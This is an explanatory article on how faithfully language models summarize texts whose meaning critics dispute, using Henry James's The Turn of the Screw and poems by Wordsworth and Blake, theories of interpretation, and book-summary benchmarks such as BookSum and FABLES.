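# How faithfully language models summarize long texts whose meaning is disputed

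## What is a faithful summary, and what makes a reading contested?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which enables it to write. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to follow instructions. People commonly use them to write summaries, which are short accounts of longer texts, often for readers who will never open the original. For a product manual, such readers need little more than accuracy. Novels, philosophical works, laws and debates are harder to summarize because competent readers disagree about what some of them mean, and a summary can get every detail right and still favor one interpretation.

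Henry James's 1898 novella *The Turn of the Screw* is a good example of a text with contested readings. Critics have argued for about a century over whether there are any ghosts in it. A young governess takes charge of two orphans, Miles and Flora, at a country house called Bly. She sees a man on a tower and later a woman across a lake. She concludes that they are the ghosts of Peter Quint, a valet, and Miss Jessel, her predecessor, and that they have come for the children. On the last page Miles dies in her arms.

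### How a model summarizes a long text

A model can process only so much text at a time. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) and covers the source, the instructions and the answer. The team behind the George Eliot Archive's *AI Analysis of George Eliot's Fiction* ran into it in the fall of 2023, when ChatGPT's answers about the novels were full of errors until the team uploaded the books one chapter at a time. Windows have grown a great deal since. In *GemPress*, Parhar (2025) relied on the window of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which holds more than a million tokens, for a script that repairs the formatting of e-books. James's novella, at a little over 40,000 words, would fill well under a tenth of that window. Developers still plan for texts that do not fit, though. JabRef's *Summarization with LLMs*, a set of requirements for a reference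 manager, specifies that summarization must work for anything from a single page to a book.

Language models usually summarize long texts in one of three ways. In a single pass, the model receives the whole text and writes the summary. In incremental updating, it summarizes the first part and then revises that summary as each further part arrives. In hierarchical merging, it summarizes each part separately and then combines the summaries, in several rounds if necessary, until one is left.

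Bago, in *Comparing Human and AI Literary Summaries*, used all three procedures (single pass, updating and merging) to summarize a Croatian children's novel, *The Brave Adventures of Lapitch*, with ChatGPT 5 Thinking on 31 August 2025. For updating and merging, Bago split the book into four parts of about 6,200 words each. Sentences averaged about 9 tokens after merging, 12 after the single pass and 17.5 after updating, and the single-pass summary was the longest of the three. Bago measured style and vocabulary, not accuracy, and one summary per procedure would be too few to rank the procedures for accuracy.

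The design of each procedure suggests how it might distort a disputed text. In Bago's version of merging, the model saw only the part summaries, not the novel. If a summary of James's early chapters states flatly that a dead valet appears at the window, the model can no longer check that claim against the governess's own excited, self-doubting account. In updating, Bago instructed the model to keep key earlier content unless something later superseded it. Nothing later in James's story quite supersedes the valet at the window, so the flat claim could remain in the summary. A single pass avoids both problems, although a model with the whole book in its context window may still make poor use of chapter III when it describes chapter XXIV. These are inferences from how the procedures work, and Bago did not test them.

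### Faithfulness, coverage and hallucination

Evaluators commonly check a summary by splitting it into claims, which are checkable statements, often one sentence long, and comparing each with the source. A summary is faithful to the degree that the source supports its claims. A hallucination is a claim that a model makes up without any basis in the source. Project Gutenberg (2025), the free e-book library, warns its readers that AI models commonly "hallucinate" incorrect details. Human writers make the same kind of mistake. CrimeReads' *On Spiritualism and the Afterlife in Henry James' Turn of the Screw* describes Quint as "the gardener", but anyone who checked the story would find that Mrs. Grose, the housekeeper at Bly, calls him the master's valet.

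Coverage is the share of a text's important content that a summary includes. A summary can be faithful but have little coverage. For example, "A governess goes to live in a country house" is faithful to Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* but omits so much that it is nearly useless. Where readers disagree about a text's meaning, coverage also means the share of defensible readings that the summary includes.

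Neither term quite covers a summary that gets every detail right but still takes a side. That requires a stricter standard, interpretive faithfulness, under which a summary must also leave open what the source leaves open and not present one defensible reading as the text's plain content. The corresponding failure is silent settlement, in which a summary adopts one contested reading without any sign that others exist.

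### Five things a summary can mishandle

Texts can leave their meaning open in different ways, and a summarizer can mishandle each differently. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's choice of a single meaning where several are legitimate. The paper starts from an old distinction between ambiguity and vagueness. An ambiguous term has two or more separate meanings; "harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term has one meaning with unclear boundaries; everybody knows what "tall" means, but there is no height at which a person becomes tall. The paper mostly discusses the two together because most of the risks it examines arise from both, but it is useful to separate them when discussing summaries.

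In the last scene of James's novella, the governess presses Miles to say whom he means by "he", and Miles answers, "Peter Quint—you devil!" His answer is ambiguous because the devil may be Quint or the governess, and a summary in which Miles curses the governess omits one of two distinct meanings. Earlier, the governess and Mrs. Grose agree that they like a boy with the spirit to be naughty, though not, the governess adds, "to the degree to contaminate." This boundary is vague because the women know what naughtiness is but cannot say where it becomes corruption, so a summarizer who calls Miles a corrupting influence sets a boundary that they leave undefined.

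What Miles did at school is a gap, a fact about the story that James withholds. The headmaster's letter gives no particulars. Mrs. Grose guesses that Miles stole, but he denies it and admits only that he "said things" to a few boys he liked. James never discloses what those things were. The information is missing rather than ambiguous or vague, so any reason a summary supplies for the expulsion is invented. James also withholds the cause of Miles's death.

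A text can also report a dispute about the world in clear language. If one speaker in a parliamentary debate predicts that a tax will raise rents and another denies it, the meaning of both claims is clear, and the summarizer's job is to attribute each to the right speaker. James's tale has a similar dispute by the lake, where the governess points at Miss Jessel and Mrs. Grose protests that nobody is there. If a summary left out Mrs. Grose's protest, anyone could find the omission by checking chapter XX. The tale also involves larger disputes about the world, such as whether the dead ever appear to the living. A reader's view on that doesn't settle how to read James, because someone certain that no ghost has ever existed can still hold that he wrote about two.

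A reading is contested when some competent readers defend it with evidence from the text and others reject it on textual grounds. Readers of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, for example, disagree about whether Miss Jessel's ghost is really there, although they all have the same sentences in front of them. An eccentric reading does not count as contested unless both sides can argue from the text. The dominant reading is the one that criticism, teaching and reference works repeat most often, and it is not necessarily the best supported.

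### Ghosts or a deluded governess

Kirby (1991), in *New criticism (apparitionist)*, calls the two camps by their usual names, apparitionists and non-apparitionists. Apparitionists think the ghosts are real and the governess is sane, while non-apparitionists think the ghosts are products of her diseased imagination. Kirby lists Oliver Evans, Robert Heilman, Charles Hoffman and Alexander Jones among the apparitionists.

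Their best evidence is in chapter V, where the governess describes the man at the window as having very red, close-curling hair, odd little whiskers, small fixed eyes, and smart clothes that are not his own. Mrs. Grose recognizes him as Peter Quint, who is dead and whom the governess says she had never heard of. The governess later argues that if she had made the figures up, she could not have described them exactly enough for Mrs. Grose to recognize them. By chapter XXI Mrs. Grose is saying "I believe", although she has been convinced by Flora's shocking language rather than by anything she has seen.

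Mrs. Grose sees nothing at the lake, but Evans argued in Partisan Review (1949) that this proves very little, because ghosts throughout literature have appeared to some people and not to others. Evans also cited a December 1898 letter, reproduced there, in which James said he wanted above all to convey the evil and danger to which the children were exposed. That would be an odd aim if he meant the ghosts to be imaginary. Evans argued that a reader who takes the tale for a case history loses the horror James was after.

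The case for delusion starts with the first apparition. The governess is walking at dusk, daydreaming that her employer, a handsome man she has met twice, will appear at a turn of the path and smile at her, when a figure appears. She writes that her imagination had "in a flash, turned real." After that, nobody confirms what she sees. Flora denies seeing anything at the lake, and Miles, in his last moments, stares at the window and sees only daylight. Edna Kenton, as Evans reports her argument, stressed that James nowhere states that the ghosts appear to anyone but the governess. Harold Goddard, quoted in Scott's *How the Screw Is Turned* (1983), thought the children innocent to the end and saw them wither "in the flame of the governess' passion."

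Edmund Wilson's essay "The Ambiguity of Henry James" made famous the theory that the governess is "a neurotic case of sex repression" and the ghosts are her hallucinations. SparkNotes, the study-guide publisher, dates the essay to 1934; Seaton (2014), in *The Turn of the Screw and Edmund Wilson*, gives 1938, when Wilson published a revised version in a book. Cranfill and Clark's *An Anatomy of The Turn of the Screw* later argued at book length that the ghosts are not real. Seaton counts James's tale among the few works that Wilson got wrong, and points out that early readers assumed the ghosts were real and that James himself called the tale a ghost story.

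Each camp can partly answer the other's best evidence, which is a large part of why the argument has lasted. In the scene where Mrs. Grose recognizes Quint, she asks whether the man is handsome, and the governess writes that she "saw the way to help her" and answers, "Remarkably!" A skeptic will notice how obliging that answer is. The governess also overstates her case later, when she claims that Mrs. Grose recognized both figures from her descriptions. In chapter VII the governess herself announces that the woman was her predecessor, and Mrs. Grose only supplies the name. Still, the governess described the man's red hair and whiskers without any help, and a non-apparitionist has to explain that. James's preface does not settle the matter, since both sides have used its remark that the governess has "authority", and Evans complained that opponents quoted it without its context.

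Another position is that the question has no answer. Seaton reports Shoshana Felman's 1977 argument that the dispute over the ghosts is only one instance of an ambiguity found in all texts. Seaton thinks this argument excuses critics too easily. New readings continue to appear. *That Ain't No Ghost, Ma'am*, an essay in Literary Matters, finds an encoded erotic subtext in the tale.

### Three summaries and a plain fact-check

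Here are three one-sentence summaries of the novella.

- Ghosts: The ghosts of a valet and a governess return to a country house to possess two children, and the boy dies as his new governess fights to save him.
- Delusion: A governess in love with her absent employer hallucinates two ghosts and frightens a boy in her care to death.
- Report: A governess says that she sees a dead valet and her dead predecessor, becomes certain that they want the two children in her care, and is holding the boy when he dies.

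Suppose a checker looks for a passage in James to support each main claim, without asking whether the narrator is reliable.

| Claim | What the checker finds | Result | Do both camps accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ghosts come to the house | The governess narrates both as present (XX, XXIV) | Pass | No |
| The ghosts want the children | She tells Mrs. Grose so (VI, VII) | Pass | No |
| She is in love with her employer | Douglas, who introduces her manuscript, agrees that she had a passion for him (prologue) | Pass | Largely |
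| She hallucinates | Her narration contradicts it; Mrs. Grose and Flora see nobody (XX) | Depends on the passage | No |
| She frightens the boy to death | His heart stops, and James gives no cause (XXIV) | Fail | No |
| She says that she sees two dead people | Her conversations with Mrs. Grose (V, VII) | Pass | Yes |
| She is holding the boy when he dies | The last paragraph (XXIV) | Pass | Yes |

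A summary of *The Turn of the Screw* that treats the ghosts as real scores very well on a faithfulness check, even though half the critics would reject it and it doesn't mention the dispute. A summary that treats the ghosts as the governess's delusion scores worse because of how the checker handles her testimony, not because the reading is weaker. She is the main witness and her sanity is in question, so a checker that takes her at her word has already accepted that the ghosts are real. A cruder checker that only looked for matching words might pass the delusion summary too, since the governess writes "my delusion" in chapter VIII while recounting what she believed at the lake.

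Both camps could accept the report summary, but a reader new to the novella would not learn from it that the meaning is disputed. The summary may also not be quite neutral, because "says that she sees" can sound like a hint that she is wrong. This is framing, which means wording and emphasis that steer interpretation without changing the stated facts.

### Where readers meet such summaries

Many readers now see machine summaries they didn't ask for. By mid-2025 Project Gutenberg had added AI-generated summaries to the pages of almost all its books. One version of its page for Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*, which lists the e-book's latest update as August 2024, has an automatic summary that focuses mainly on the opening scene by the fire and leaves out the question of whether the ghosts are real. A later version, which lists an update of July 2026, has a different summary, also from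 an unnamed model, that describes the governess as becoming "convinced" of supernatural forces and the tale as having a "deliberate ambiguity". The later summary handles the ghosts much better, but "deliberate" is a claim about James's intentions that Evans and Seaton would both dispute.

E-book software goes further by letting readers ask questions. Amazon (2025), on a page it updated in July 2026, describes three features for Kindle customers in the United States. Recaps refreshes readers' memory of books they have finished, Story So Far covers a book up to the reader's current place, and Ask this Book answers questions about plot, characters and themes. Writer Beware's *Kindle's New Gen AI-Powered Ask This Book Feature Raises Rights Concerns* (2025) quotes an announcement offering answers about a character's motive or the significance of a scene, which are the kinds of things critics argue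 about.

According to Amazon, Ask this Book by default draws only on the text up to the reader's current position, to avoid spoilers. That could matter with a book like James's. A reader who stopped at the end of chapter V and asked who the man at the window was would have read the strongest evidence for a ghost, but not the scene fifteen chapters later in which Mrs. Grose looks across the lake and sees nobody.

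## Can any summary avoid interpreting?

A summary in which James's governess "says that she sees" two dead people comes close to neutrality, but it may still hint that she is wrong. A skeptic could reply that no rewording would fix this, because summarizing a text always means interpreting it. The argument goes like this:

1. A summary is shorter than its source, so whoever writes it has to select.
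2. Selecting requires a judgment about what is important.
3. What seems important depends on how the summarizer reads the text.
4. Therefore, every summary takes a side on what the text means.

If the argument works, interpretive faithfulness is an impossible standard, and silent settlement happens in every summary.

### Testing the premises

It is hard to deny that summarizers select. A summary of a novel that left nothing out would be the novel.

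A program can select text without judging its importance, for example by copying the first sentence of every chapter. Such exceptions don't help much, because few people would want the result, and whoever chose the rule presumably thought that first sentences matter.

What counts as important in a text depends on how it is read. In *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation*, Asher and Paul (2018) argue that nobody can make sense of a set of facts without a bias, meaning assumptions that lead someone to connect the facts in one way and not another. For example, someone who sees the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and thinks that each number is the sum of the previous two will guess that 5 comes next, while someone who sees the counting numbers with every odd one repeated will guess 3. They also give the sentences "Julie isn't coming. The meeting has been cancelled." Perhaps the cancellation kept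 Julie away, or perhaps her absence led to the cancellation. Summarizers face this problem constantly, because they merge sentences and may add a "because" when they do. But a summarizer can leave the cause open by writing that Julie isn't coming and the meeting is off.

The premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. They show only that a summary depends on some reading of the text, and the conclusion requires that reading to be disputed. People who disagree about what a text means can still agree about which parts of it matter.

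Fish's *What Makes an Interpretation Acceptable?* compares two critics' readings of William Blake's poem "The Tyger". Kathleen Raine argued in 1954 that the tiger is evil, and that the answer to Blake's question of whether the maker of the Lamb also made the tiger is "beyond all possible doubt, No." Ten years later E. D. Hirsch was equally sure that the poem celebrates "the holiness of tigerness". Both cited the word "forests" as evidence. Raine said Blake used it only for the fallen natural world, while Hirsch thought it suggested tall, straight forms and an orderly world. Yet they agreed that the word and the question were important. Both could accept a summary in which a speaker asks a tiger who could have made it, and whether the same maker made the Lamb.

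The skeptic can repair the argument by adding that any reading deep enough to guide the choice of what to include is open to dispute. Whether that is true depends on where meaning comes from, which theorists of interpretation disagree about.

### The poem's tensions and the poet's meaning

The critic Cleanth Brooks, in *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, argued against treating a poem as a statement that prose could make equally well. He compared a poem's structure to that of a ballet or a play, which reaches its conclusion through conflict, and called that conclusion "an equilibrium of forces, not a formula". On this view, a summary can state a poem's subject and describe its tensions, but it can't reproduce the balance between them, and readers should never mistake it for the poem. A summary that stated a single message would be worse, because it would resolve tensions the poet had kept in balance.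 The point applies less obviously to a law or a policy report.

Brooks still had firm views about what particular poems mean. In the first four lines of William Wordsworth's eight-line poem "A slumber did my spirit seal", the speaker recalls having had no fears, because "she" seemed beyond the reach of time. In the last four, she has no motion or force, neither hears nor sees, and rolls around with the earth among rocks, stones and trees. Pettersson's *What Interpretive Divergence Can Teach Literary Semantics* describes the dispute over what this means. Brooks thought earthly time holds her "in its most powerful and horrible image", while F. W. Bateson thought she is "actually more alive now that she is dead", because she has joined the life of nature.

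Hirsch believed that critics should choose between such readings by asking what the author meant. In *The Aims of Interpretation*, he separates a text's meaning from its significance, which is how that meaning relates to something outside the text, such as another era or a reader's values. He grants that the same words can support many meanings, and that following the author's is an ethical choice the text does not require. But he still thinks readers should try to recover the author's meaning and can in principle succeed, although never with absolute certainty.

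This theory answers the skeptic's worry about selection. In *Objective Interpretation*, Hirsch (1960) accepts that every interpretation is incomplete, but says that an incomplete one can still have the right emphases. By this standard, a summarizer can leave out nine-tenths of a book without distorting it, as long as the summary keeps the author's emphases. Hirsch would want a summary to convey what the author meant and to keep that separate from the text's significance for modern readers.

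It is hard to find out what the author meant. Hirsch argued that Brooks's and Bateson's readings were incompatible, and preferred Bateson's because Wordsworth probably regarded rocks and trees as deeply alive in 1799. Pettersson finds this argument weak because Hirsch offered little biographical evidence, misdated the poem (Wordsworth most likely wrote it in late 1798) and credited Bateson with a study of the poet's outlook that Bateson had not made. Pettersson still leans towards Bateson's reading, partly because in "Tintern Abbey", written less than half a year earlier, Wordsworth describes a spirit that "rolls through all things". This evidence is good enough for a summary to say that Wordsworth probably meant she lives on in nature, but not to state it as fact.

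### Who decides which readings are allowed?

Stanley Fish thought that no text has a meaning of its own before someone interprets it, so critics like Hirsch were looking for something that does not exist. In *Interpreting the Variorum* (1976), he argued that critics choose between an interpretation "that is unacknowledged as such" and one they at least recognize as an interpretation, never between interpretation and objectivity.

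Fish's best-known evidence comes from a classroom in Buffalo in 1971. One class had left an assignment on the blackboard, a column of linguists' surnames. Fish drew a frame around it, wrote "p. 43" above it and told the next class, who were studying seventeenth-century religious verse, that it was a poem. The students interpreted "Jacobs" as Jacob's ladder, "Rosenbaum" as a rose tree standing for the Virgin Mary, and "Thorne" as the crown of thorns. Fish concluded that readers find poetic features because they are already looking for them, and that what they look for depends on their interpretive community, a group whose members share ways of reading.

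A summarizer who promises only to describe a text is still interpreting it. When the critic Stephen Booth said of Shakespeare's sonnets, "I mean to describe them, not to explain them," Stanley Fish replied that any description already assumes a view of what there is to describe.

Fish's blackboard episode is good evidence that expectations can produce a reading, but weaker evidence that a text contains nothing apart from its readings. Both classes could have copied out the same names in the same order, and the students who read the list as a poem struggled with "Hayes", the name that fitted it worst. Fish could answer that recognizing a list of names is also a shared habit. That may be right, but a summarizer only needs readers to agree on such details, whatever the source of their agreement.

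Fish did not think every interpretation was acceptable, either. Critics would dismiss a claim that William Faulkner's story "A Rose for Emily" was about Eskimos. But if a letter turned up in which Faulkner claimed to be an Eskimo changeling, Fish expected that critics would soon be writing Eskimo readings. There are real limits on interpretation, but the community sets them and they can change. Fish's theory doesn't strictly require anything of a summary because, as the literary scholar Jeffrey R. Wilson explains, Fish was describing how people interpret, not prescribing how they should. But anyone who took the 1976 remark as advice would want a summary to disclose whose reading it follows.

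Umberto Eco, a novelist and scholar of signs, argues that some limits on interpretation come from the text itself. *Interpretation and Overinterpretation* (Eco, 1990) describes a letter about a basket of figs that someone finds in a bottle long after the figs and the people involved are gone. The finder may suspect an allegory or a private code. Eco says the letter can mean many things but not everything, and that it certainly says there was once a basket of figs.

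In *Intentio Lectoris*, Eco (1988) adopts a test from Augustine that accepts an interpretation of one passage if the rest of the text confirms it and rejects it if another passage challenges it. Eco tried the test on *The Imitation of Christ*, a medieval devotional book, by reading it as if the modern French novelist Céline had written it. A few sentences fit this reading well, but most did not. The test can rule out bad readings, but it doesn't identify a best one.

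Eco also argues against critics who hold that every reading is a misreading. Suppose someone is given two texts and an interpretation, and must say which text the interpretation misreads. If one answer is wrong, then a text limits even how it can be misread. Fish could again reply that people agree on the answer because they share habits.

Eco's test is necessary for summaries but lenient. It excludes any claim that another passage contradicts, which would catch many errors. But a summary that gave either Brooks's or Bateson's reading of Wordsworth could still pass.

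In the 1956 paper "Essentially Contested Concepts", the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people who use words such as "democracy" and "art" will always disagree about their proper use, and that each side can have good reasons. If a pamphlet calls for more democracy, a summarizer who changes this to "majority rule" takes a side in that disagreement. Keeping the pamphlet's own word is safer. If the pamphlet defines democracy, the summarizer should report the definition and attribute it to the pamphlet. The passage may then be perfectly clear even though the concept remains contested.

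### Interpretation comes in degrees

The main reply to the skeptic is that "interpreting" covers everything from understanding English to taking a side in a quarrel. Eco's example of Ronald Reagan's microphone test shows the difference. Before a public speech, Reagan said he would start bombing the Soviet Union in a few minutes, and afterward said he had been joking. Eco points out that one could tell this as the story of a joke, a joke Reagan shouldn't have made, or a threat disguised as a joke. All three versions start from the literal meaning of his words.

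Suppose three people summarize the incident. One writes that Reagan said he was about to bomb the Soviet Union and later said he had been joking. Another writes that he joked about bombing it, and a third writes that he threatened to bomb it. All three had to interpret Reagan's words in the sense of understanding them. But the first summary leaves his motive open, while the second accepts his explanation that he was joking and the third rejects it.

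Including a claim in a summary also differs from asserting it. A summarizer can mention the housekeeper's protest in James's novella without saying she is right. Razeghi (2026) draws a similar line for language models in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*. The paper defines "interpretive misplacement" as treating a model's reading as settled meaning without declaring its assumptions, preserving defensible alternatives or showing readers the supporting passages. Under Razeghi's proposal, models can still produce readings, but people should treat them as candidates. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no new experiments, so it doesn't show how often models fail in this way.

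### When an omission decides the dispute

The distinction between including and asserting is less useful when a summarizer asserts nothing disputed but leaves something out. Asher and Paul compare how news outlets introduced the April 2017 March for Science. The *New York Times* wrote that the march had made people grapple with "the proper role of science in our civic life", and mentioned responses from both people who would attend and people who would not. Newsbusters wrote that thousands were interested in attending, but that the event was "fraught with conflict" and that many "actual scientists" had refused to take part. Asher and Paul find hardly any openly evaluative language in either opening. They attribute the opposite impressions mainly to which events each writer chose and how the writer connected them. "Actual scientists" is a little pointed, though, so the example doesn't involve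 omission alone.

Wordsworth's poem provides a cleaner example. A summary could read, "The speaker once had no fears; now she has no motion or force, and neither hears nor sees." The poem supports every word of this, and neither Brooks nor Bateson would deny any of it. But the summary leaves out the last two lines, about the turning earth and the rocks, stones and trees. According to Pettersson, another critic, P. D. Juhl, thought the whole debate depended on whether the rolling in those lines is gentle or violent. The omission settles the dispute, because someone who knew only the summary would picture a lifeless body and have no way to reach Bateson's reading.

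A summary must therefore also keep the evidence that each side depends on. Here that requires adding one clause, "as the earth rolls her round with rocks, stones and trees".

It would be much harder in a long novel with dozens of disputes, and even this poem has other disputed points. Brian Caraher has argued for a reading in which "she" is the speaker's own spirit, and for another in which the speaker confesses to a murder. A summary that begins "A woman has died" rules out the first. Pettersson finds the murder reading far-fetched, and most summarizers would ignore it. But ignoring it is a judgment about which readings are worth taking seriously, and the skeptic is right, at least, that no summarizer can avoid making some judgments of that kind.

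### A standard most of these theories allow

When a text is the subject of a known dispute, a summary should state without qualification only what competent readers on each side accept. It should keep as many of the passages each side relies on as its length allows. If it adopts a contested reading, it should say that this is a reading.

Eco and Gallie could accept this fairly easily. Brooks could too, as long as nobody mistook the summary for the poem. Hirsch would probably object to reserving space for a reading that the author did not intend. But he also admits that nobody can be certain what an author meant, so a summary that called one reading more probable and explained why should answer most of his objection.

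At least in its most radical form, Fish's theory is incompatible with any standard of faithfulness, including this one. In 1976 Fish wrote that the theory removed "the obligation to be right" and required only that a critic be interesting. In the later, milder chapter on Blake, Fish agrees that critics are right to rule out some readings and denies only that the text itself rules them out. A summarizer who held this milder view could still follow the standard by treating "what both sides accept" as a fact about today's readers, but would have to revise the summary when those readers changed their minds.

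## What do benchmarks for summarizing long texts measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers built several benchmarks for summaries of books. Depending on the benchmark, a summary scores well if it resembles a study guide, if a reader can follow it, or if people who know the book accept its claims. None of these benchmarks scores a summary on whether it leaves a disputed question open. Under some of the scoring rules, a summary of *The Turn of the Screw* could score higher if it stated whether the ghosts are real than if it left the question open.

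Most of the published scores come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced those, so the scores are not a reliable estimate of how often a model of December 2026 gets a plot wrong. The scoring rules are less outdated, because what they count doesn't depend on how good the model is.

### Matching a study guide

*BookSum* (Kryściński, Rajani and colleagues, 2021) pairs novels, plays and stories from Project Gutenberg with summaries from study guides such as SparkNotes, CliffsNotes and Shmoop. It includes 217 titles and 405 pairings of a whole book with a summary. The average book has about 113,000 tokens and the average summary about 1,200. The study guide's summary serves as the reference summary, which a model's summary should resemble.

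The models of the time, such as BART, T5 and PEGASUS, could not take in a typical chapter, so each model summarized single paragraphs and a program joined the summaries with the highest model confidence. The main scores came from ROUGE, a family of measures based on shared words. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is twice the number of words that two summaries share, divided by the total number of words in both. T5 scored highest on whole books, with 39.9 out of 100. That was respectable, since a program that used the study guide to pick sentences from the book scored only 46.3.

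This kind of score could favor one reading over another. Suppose the study guide's sentence is "The governess sees the ghosts of Quint and Jessel", which has nine words. Four possible sentences from a model would score as follows.

| Model's sentence | Words shared with the guide | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The governess sees two ghosts | 4 | 57 |
| The governess sees no ghosts | 4 | 57 |
| The governess says that she sees two ghosts | 4 | 47 |
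| The governess imagines two ghosts | 3 | 43 |

The sentence that agrees with the guide ties for the best score. The neutral sentence loses points for its extra words, and the delusion sentence loses more. If the guide's writer had thought the ghosts were imaginary, the delusion sentence would have scored higher. Study guides often repeat the dominant reading, so that reading will usually have the advantage.

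But the flat denial in the second row scores as well as the sentence that agrees with the guide, so ROUGE is too crude to favor any reading consistently. Kryściński and colleagues themselves call it inadequate for summaries that paraphrase this freely. A measure that compared meanings would score the denial lower, but it would also penalize every departure from the guide's reading more reliably, which is a worse flaw when the text's meaning is disputed.

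While cleaning the dataset's study guides, the team removed analysis that did not relate directly to the summary. That analysis is where a guide would normally mention that critics disagree. The team also kept more than one guide for some books, but when they compared a sample, the guides covered the same content in different words rather than offering different interpretations.

Three people also rated each sampled summary from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency. They rated factual accuracy only for summaries of single paragraphs, because checking a chapter or a book would have taken too long. The dataset has stayed in use longer than the models, and *NexusSum* (2025) tested a newer summarization system on it and on film and television scripts.

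### Judging a summary without the book

By 2023, models had memorized some of the reference summaries used to test them. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, found that GPT-4 could complete several of the study-guide summaries in BookSum from their opening words. To avoid this problem, they bought 100 books less than a year old and checked that no summaries of them were online.

Later teams also mostly used recently published books. This is a sensible way to stop a model from reciting what it has memorized, but it excludes the books that critics have argued about. A novel published last spring has no long-running dispute like the one over whether the ghosts in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw* are real. People often want summaries of famous books, though, and tests of those summaries need to cover the model's memory of old criticism.

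Four annotators with proofreading experience read GPT-4's summaries of the new books without seeing the books themselves. They marked anything confusing and wrote a question about it. Chang and colleagues sorted the 1,193 marked passages into eight types of coherence error. When annotators checked the marks, they agreed with 79.7% of one another's and 78.2% of GPT-4's, so the team used GPT-4 for the rest of the marking. A summary's score is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds no error. With hierarchical merging of small chunks, Claude 2 scored 91.1, GPT-4 89.1 and LLaMA 2 72.4. GPT-4 scored only 82.5 with incremental updating.

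The most common error was leaving a person or thing unexplained. For example, an annotator asked who "a mysterious man" in one summary was. Missing motives and ambiguous wording also counted as errors. An annotator would have the same question about a summary of James that said "a strange man appears at the window", but not about one that said "the ghost of a dead valet appears at the window". Similarly, "Miles dies" would leave an annotator wondering why, while "the governess frightens Miles to death" includes a cause. Without the book, an evaluator can't tell whether the summarizer left out an explanation or Henry James never gave one.

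A careful summarizer could still avoid the penalty by writing that James never gives the cause of death. That answers the question honestly, and a reasonable evaluator might well accept it. Summaries that are just vague about the cause would lose points, and so would some that keep James's own wording.

### From sentences to claims

Checking whether a summary is true requires someone who knows the book. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent books for pleasure. Five models summarized each book by hierarchical merging, and the readers checked 3,158 claims from the 130 summaries. Unlike much of the research on how well models handle long texts, this study provides direct evidence about their summaries of such texts.

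The procedure has four steps. Suppose it begins with a summary of James that includes the sentence "The governess imagines the ghosts."

GPT-4 first split the summary into claims, with instructions to make each claim understandable on its own and to supply its time, place and cause where possible. One claim might be "The governess at Bly imagines the ghosts of Peter Quint and Miss Jessel." This separates the claim from any qualification elsewhere in the summary. In a check of 20 summaries, the lists of claims left out 3.8% of the sentences, most of them generic statements. A closing remark such as "the tale remains ambiguous" might be left out because it seems generic.

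The second step is to find evidence. A reader could quote the scene at the lake in favor of the claim, or the description of Quint against it. Annotators complained that claims about themes were the hardest to support, because the evidence was spread throughout the book. The team also tried a search program that retrieved the five most relevant passages, each up to 256 tokens long. In a text as long as James's novella, those passages would contain 2% or 3% of the words, so they could easily leave out one side's evidence.

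At the third step, the reader chooses one of four labels: faithful, unfaithful, partial support or can't verify. A non-apparitionist would presumably call the claim faithful and an apparitionist would call it unfaithful. Someone who thinks James left the matter open would choose "can't verify". All three may have read the book with equal care. For most books in the study a single reader labeled everything, so the label on a disputed claim would depend on whom the researchers happened to hire. (Other researchers have asked authors to judge summaries of their own stories, which changes whose reading counts but still relies on one person.)

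The last step is to average the labels. If the summary has 20 claims and the other 19 are correct, it scores 100% with the non-apparitionist and 95% with either of the others. Getting Quint's hair color wrong would lower the score by five points, as much as a wrong answer to the question that critics have argued over for a century.

A summary can also lose points for reporting the dispute honestly. Suppose the summary said instead that critics disagree about whether the ghosts are real. That is true, but the novella doesn't mention any critics, so a strict annotator would have to mark it "can't verify". This summary would score 95%, while one that adopted the annotator's own reading without mentioning the dispute would score 100%. A summarizer could avoid this by keeping to what the story says and writing that only the governess reports seeing the ghosts.

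The results for summaries generated in February 2024, as percentages of claims, were as follows.

| Model | Faithful | Unfaithful | Partial support | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 4.6 | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6 | 7.6 | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5 | 11.3 | 13.1 | 4.1 |
| Mixtral | 68.7 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.7 |

Open questions would probably fall in the last column, which is nearly empty. Perhaps recent popular novels leave little open, or perhaps readers prefer to give a definite answer. Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the unfaithful claims and classed 7.2% of the reasons for rejection as subjective. In one case, a summary said that a character named Forest was torn between protecting his sister and confronting his past actions. The reader replied, "I don't think Forest makes any real effort to confront his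 past actions". The dataset records the claim as an error, although another reader could reasonably defend it.

For two of the books, the team hired a second reader, who gave the same label as the first on 91.3% of 115 claims. This suggests that the labels are reliable for claims about plot. But the two readers could still have disagreed about every claim that required much interpretation, if there were only a few.

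The team then tested whether models could replace the readers. They used only the claims labeled faithful or unfaithful, because they considered the other two labels more subjective. Even so, the best automatic checker, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its context window, was unreliable at catching unfaithful claims. It scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 means catching all of them with no false alarms.

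### True, false and nothing in between

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) presents NoCha, which tests how well models check claims about books. The test involves no summaries, so it is indirect evidence about them. Twenty-three readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, all but four of them from 2023 or 2024. Each pair has one true and one false claim about the same event. In an example from the NoCha website, the claims differ on whether a character can work out what kind of portal a key opens. A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing would earn 25%.

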